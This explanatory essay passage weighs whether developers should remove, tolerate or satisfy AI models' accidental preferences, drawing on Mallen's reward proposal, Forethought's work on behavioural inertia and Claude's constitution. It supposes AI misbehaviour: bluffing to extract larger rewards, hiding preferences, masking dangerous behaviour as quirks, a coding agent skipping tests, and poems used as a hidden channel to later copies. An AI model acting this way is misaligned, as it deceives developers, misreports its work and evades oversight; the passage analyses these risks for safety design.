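The AI might come to want more. People get used to good fortune, and Mallen worries about a similar "hedonic adaptation" in AIs. An AI with a guaranteed score may also stop trying after its code repeatedly fails the tests. Developers would then be tempted to train it to work harder, which could teach it to care more about the bonus and less about losing the guaranteed score. Mallen proposes measuring S again after training, but this fails if nothing developers can easily provide is enough any more. The objection seems serious because every developer wants an AI that tries hard, and it may be impossible to increase effort without reducing contentment.

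The AI might also learn to bargain. Threats shouldn't work, because the developer withholds rewards for subversive behaviour, but bluffing might. In the example above, the AI could reject a guaranteed 92 and take the gamble, losing almost nothing, to make the developer think it needs more. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to bluff, because it gains nothing from higher rewards on later tasks. An AI that does bluff has a preference that extends beyond the task, which the test was not built to measure. Money and computing time, unlike a score, have no maximum, so a developer who uses them as rewards should set a limit before making the first offer.

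Developers could misidentify the preference. An AI may doubt that they will pay, or hide what it wants because it expects disapproval. Mallen tried a version of the test on Claude Opus 4.6, asking it a history question and offering $50 for charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two attempts, the model chose the donation while denying that it had preferences of this kind. In the other, it declined to choose. The first attempt had a design error that made the certain option at least as good as the gamble, so the trial says very little about what Claude prefers, though it does show how hard it can be to get an answer. (Mallen donated the money anyway.)

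The opposite mistake, dismissing a dangerous action as a harmless quirk, would be worse. A developer who has accepted many odd preferences may make it, and an AI could use its quirks to hide dangerous behaviour. A developer might also stop investigating suspicious behaviour after finding a deal that seems to explain it. Mallen suggests satisfying only preferences that people can readily understand.

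Finally, satisfying a preference could reinforce it. If a developer gave the AI reward to satisfy it and used the resulting update in the deployed model, training would strengthen whatever the AI had just done, including mediocre work. In Mallen's version, the update never reaches the deployed model, so the reward doesn't change that model. But the developer may still train the AI's successor on records of the AI's work, which could pass on the preference.

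### How present behaviour carries over

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence much more capable ones. It is mainly about documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI writes to apply up to three months ahead. But it describes four kinds of inertia that could make the behaviour last much longer, though not all of them protect traits that nobody chose.

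Direct inertia covers everything that passes from one model to the next without a human decision, mostly through training data that models write, as the owl preference did. Anthropic says Claude writes several kinds of training data and ranks possible responses, all of which can help train later versions. A Claude model with an unnoticed liking for some turn of phrase could therefore pass it on through the examples it writes and the responses it ranks highly. Models may also learn from what people write about them online, so jokes about a chatbot's quirk could help preserve it.

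Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be easy to change, because developers can create training data that shows the opposite behaviour. Broad attitudes may be much harder to change. Even when a harmless-looking trait would be easy to correct, that will happen only if somebody notices it and thinks it worth the trouble.

Institutional inertia inside a company makes its spec hard to change, because many teams have to agree on it, its writers become attached to it, and engineers build training around it. This doesn't directly protect an accidental quirk, which nobody wrote down or argued for. But companies are also cautious about large changes to the current model, because they know how it behaves across billions of conversations and a change could bring new faults. That caution can protect a quirk that comes with something valuable, like the milder flattery that remained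 after OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o.

Users and outside developers come to depend on a model's traits whether or not anyone chose them. Users get used to a model's manner, which is part of why OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o. Companies build software around what a model does. If a program recognises the end of an answer by the model's usual closing phrase, removing that phrase will break the program. This inertia affects only current uses of AI, and the most important uses may not exist yet.

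Public expectations mostly protect behaviour that people know about and value. If everyone expects chatbots to be politically impartial, a company that makes one partisan will face protests. An obscure quirk gets no such protection, though a popular one might.

Satisfying a preference would add to this inertia. The developer would then have a written policy for accommodating an accidental trait, staff who carry it out, and perhaps users who expect it. Mallen sees an advantage in setting a precedent, because AIs that have seen developers keep their word have more reason to cooperate. But the same precedent makes a mistaken promise harder to withdraw. The developer may also be unable to withdraw it quietly, because a published promise to a model would probably spread throughout the training data, as thezvi expects Anthropic's constitution and the discussion of it to do in *Open Problems With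 Claude's Constitution*.

Forethought recommends preparing for changes by writing alternative specs, building training data and tests for them, and trying them on internal models. It also urges particular care at "wet cement" moments, when a new feature or ability arrives and no default exists yet. A company's first promise to satisfy a model's preference looks like such a moment. Limiting the promise to one model or a fixed period would let the company keep it without committing to do the same for every later model.

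### What Claude's constitution says

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) describes the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic writes that it inevitably shapes Claude's personality, and that once it has decided to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action". On this view, leaving a trait alone is not neutral, and the company is responsible for traits that come from default training as well as those it trains deliberately.

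That principle doesn't determine which traits to shape, and either shaping a trait or leaving it alone can be a mistake. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the document, warn that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this didn't help them, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Correcting a quirk with a rigid rule could have a similarly bad effect on how Claude sees itself.

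Leaving behaviour to default training has its own risks. Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests where they acted as agents, and it now largely blames gaps in their safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat without tools. In these unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on tendencies from pretraining.

The constitution lists traits that Anthropic hopes Claude will have, including curiosity, warmth and a playful wit. Anthropic expects that some of Claude's other traits won't fit this vision, and hopes Claude can recognise its own "mistakes, flaws, and quirks" without giving up its commitment to safety and ethics. This comes close to tolerating quirks, as long as the more important values hold. Anthropic also wants to avoid Claude masking any internal states it may have, which is a reason not to train away only the outward signs of a preference.

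A few passages in the document favor satisfying preferences. It refers to Claude as "it", but says that Claude may develop a preference for another pronoun during training, even if nobody aims for this, and that Anthropic is open to changing the word. Using a different pronoun would take almost no effort. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of models it has released or used significantly, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it and record its preferences about future models, though the company doesn't promise to act on them.

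These commitments differ from Mallen's payments because Anthropic makes them partly out of concern for Claude's possible wellbeing and doesn't present weight storage as a reward that Claude can lose by misbehaving. An unconditional promise may be easier to believe, but it gives the model less reason to behave well.

### Removing, tolerating or satisfying one preference

Suppose a coding agent likes to end every job by writing a short poem about the work and saving it in the project's files. When its context window is nearly full, it sometimes skips the final tests to fit the poem in. The agent does a million jobs a day, and each poem takes 60 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the poems cost $600 a day.

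| Policy | What the developer does | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Trains the agent on jobs that end without a poem | Training, new safety tests and possible side effects | Stopping the poems but not whatever makes the agent put its own aims before the job |
| Tolerate | Leaves the agent alone and counts the poems in each new version | $600 a day, plus the skipped tests | Assuming that a habit that is harmless in small projects will be harmless in hospital software |
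| Satisfy | Reserves room for a poem after the tests have run, unless the agent has behaved dangerously | $600 a day, plus the work of measuring the preference and keeping the promise | Misreading what the agent wants |

The last error could be serious. If later copies of the agent read the project's files, the agent may value the poems as a way to influence those copies, and the developer would have given it a reliable way to send them messages. Saving the poems where no other copy can read them would remove this risk. It would also test the agent's motive, because an agent that only likes writing poems should be just as content with the new location.

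Reserving room for the poem in a few thousand jobs would cost very little and help the developer choose between satisfying the preference and training it away. If the agent stops skipping tests, the preference was causing the harm, and satisfying it is probably cheaper and safer than retraining. If the agent keeps skipping them, the poem was not the main reason, and training it away would remove the poems without fixing the real fault. If the agent had never skipped a test to write a poem, there would be no conflict to resolve, and the developer could tolerate the poems and keep counting them.
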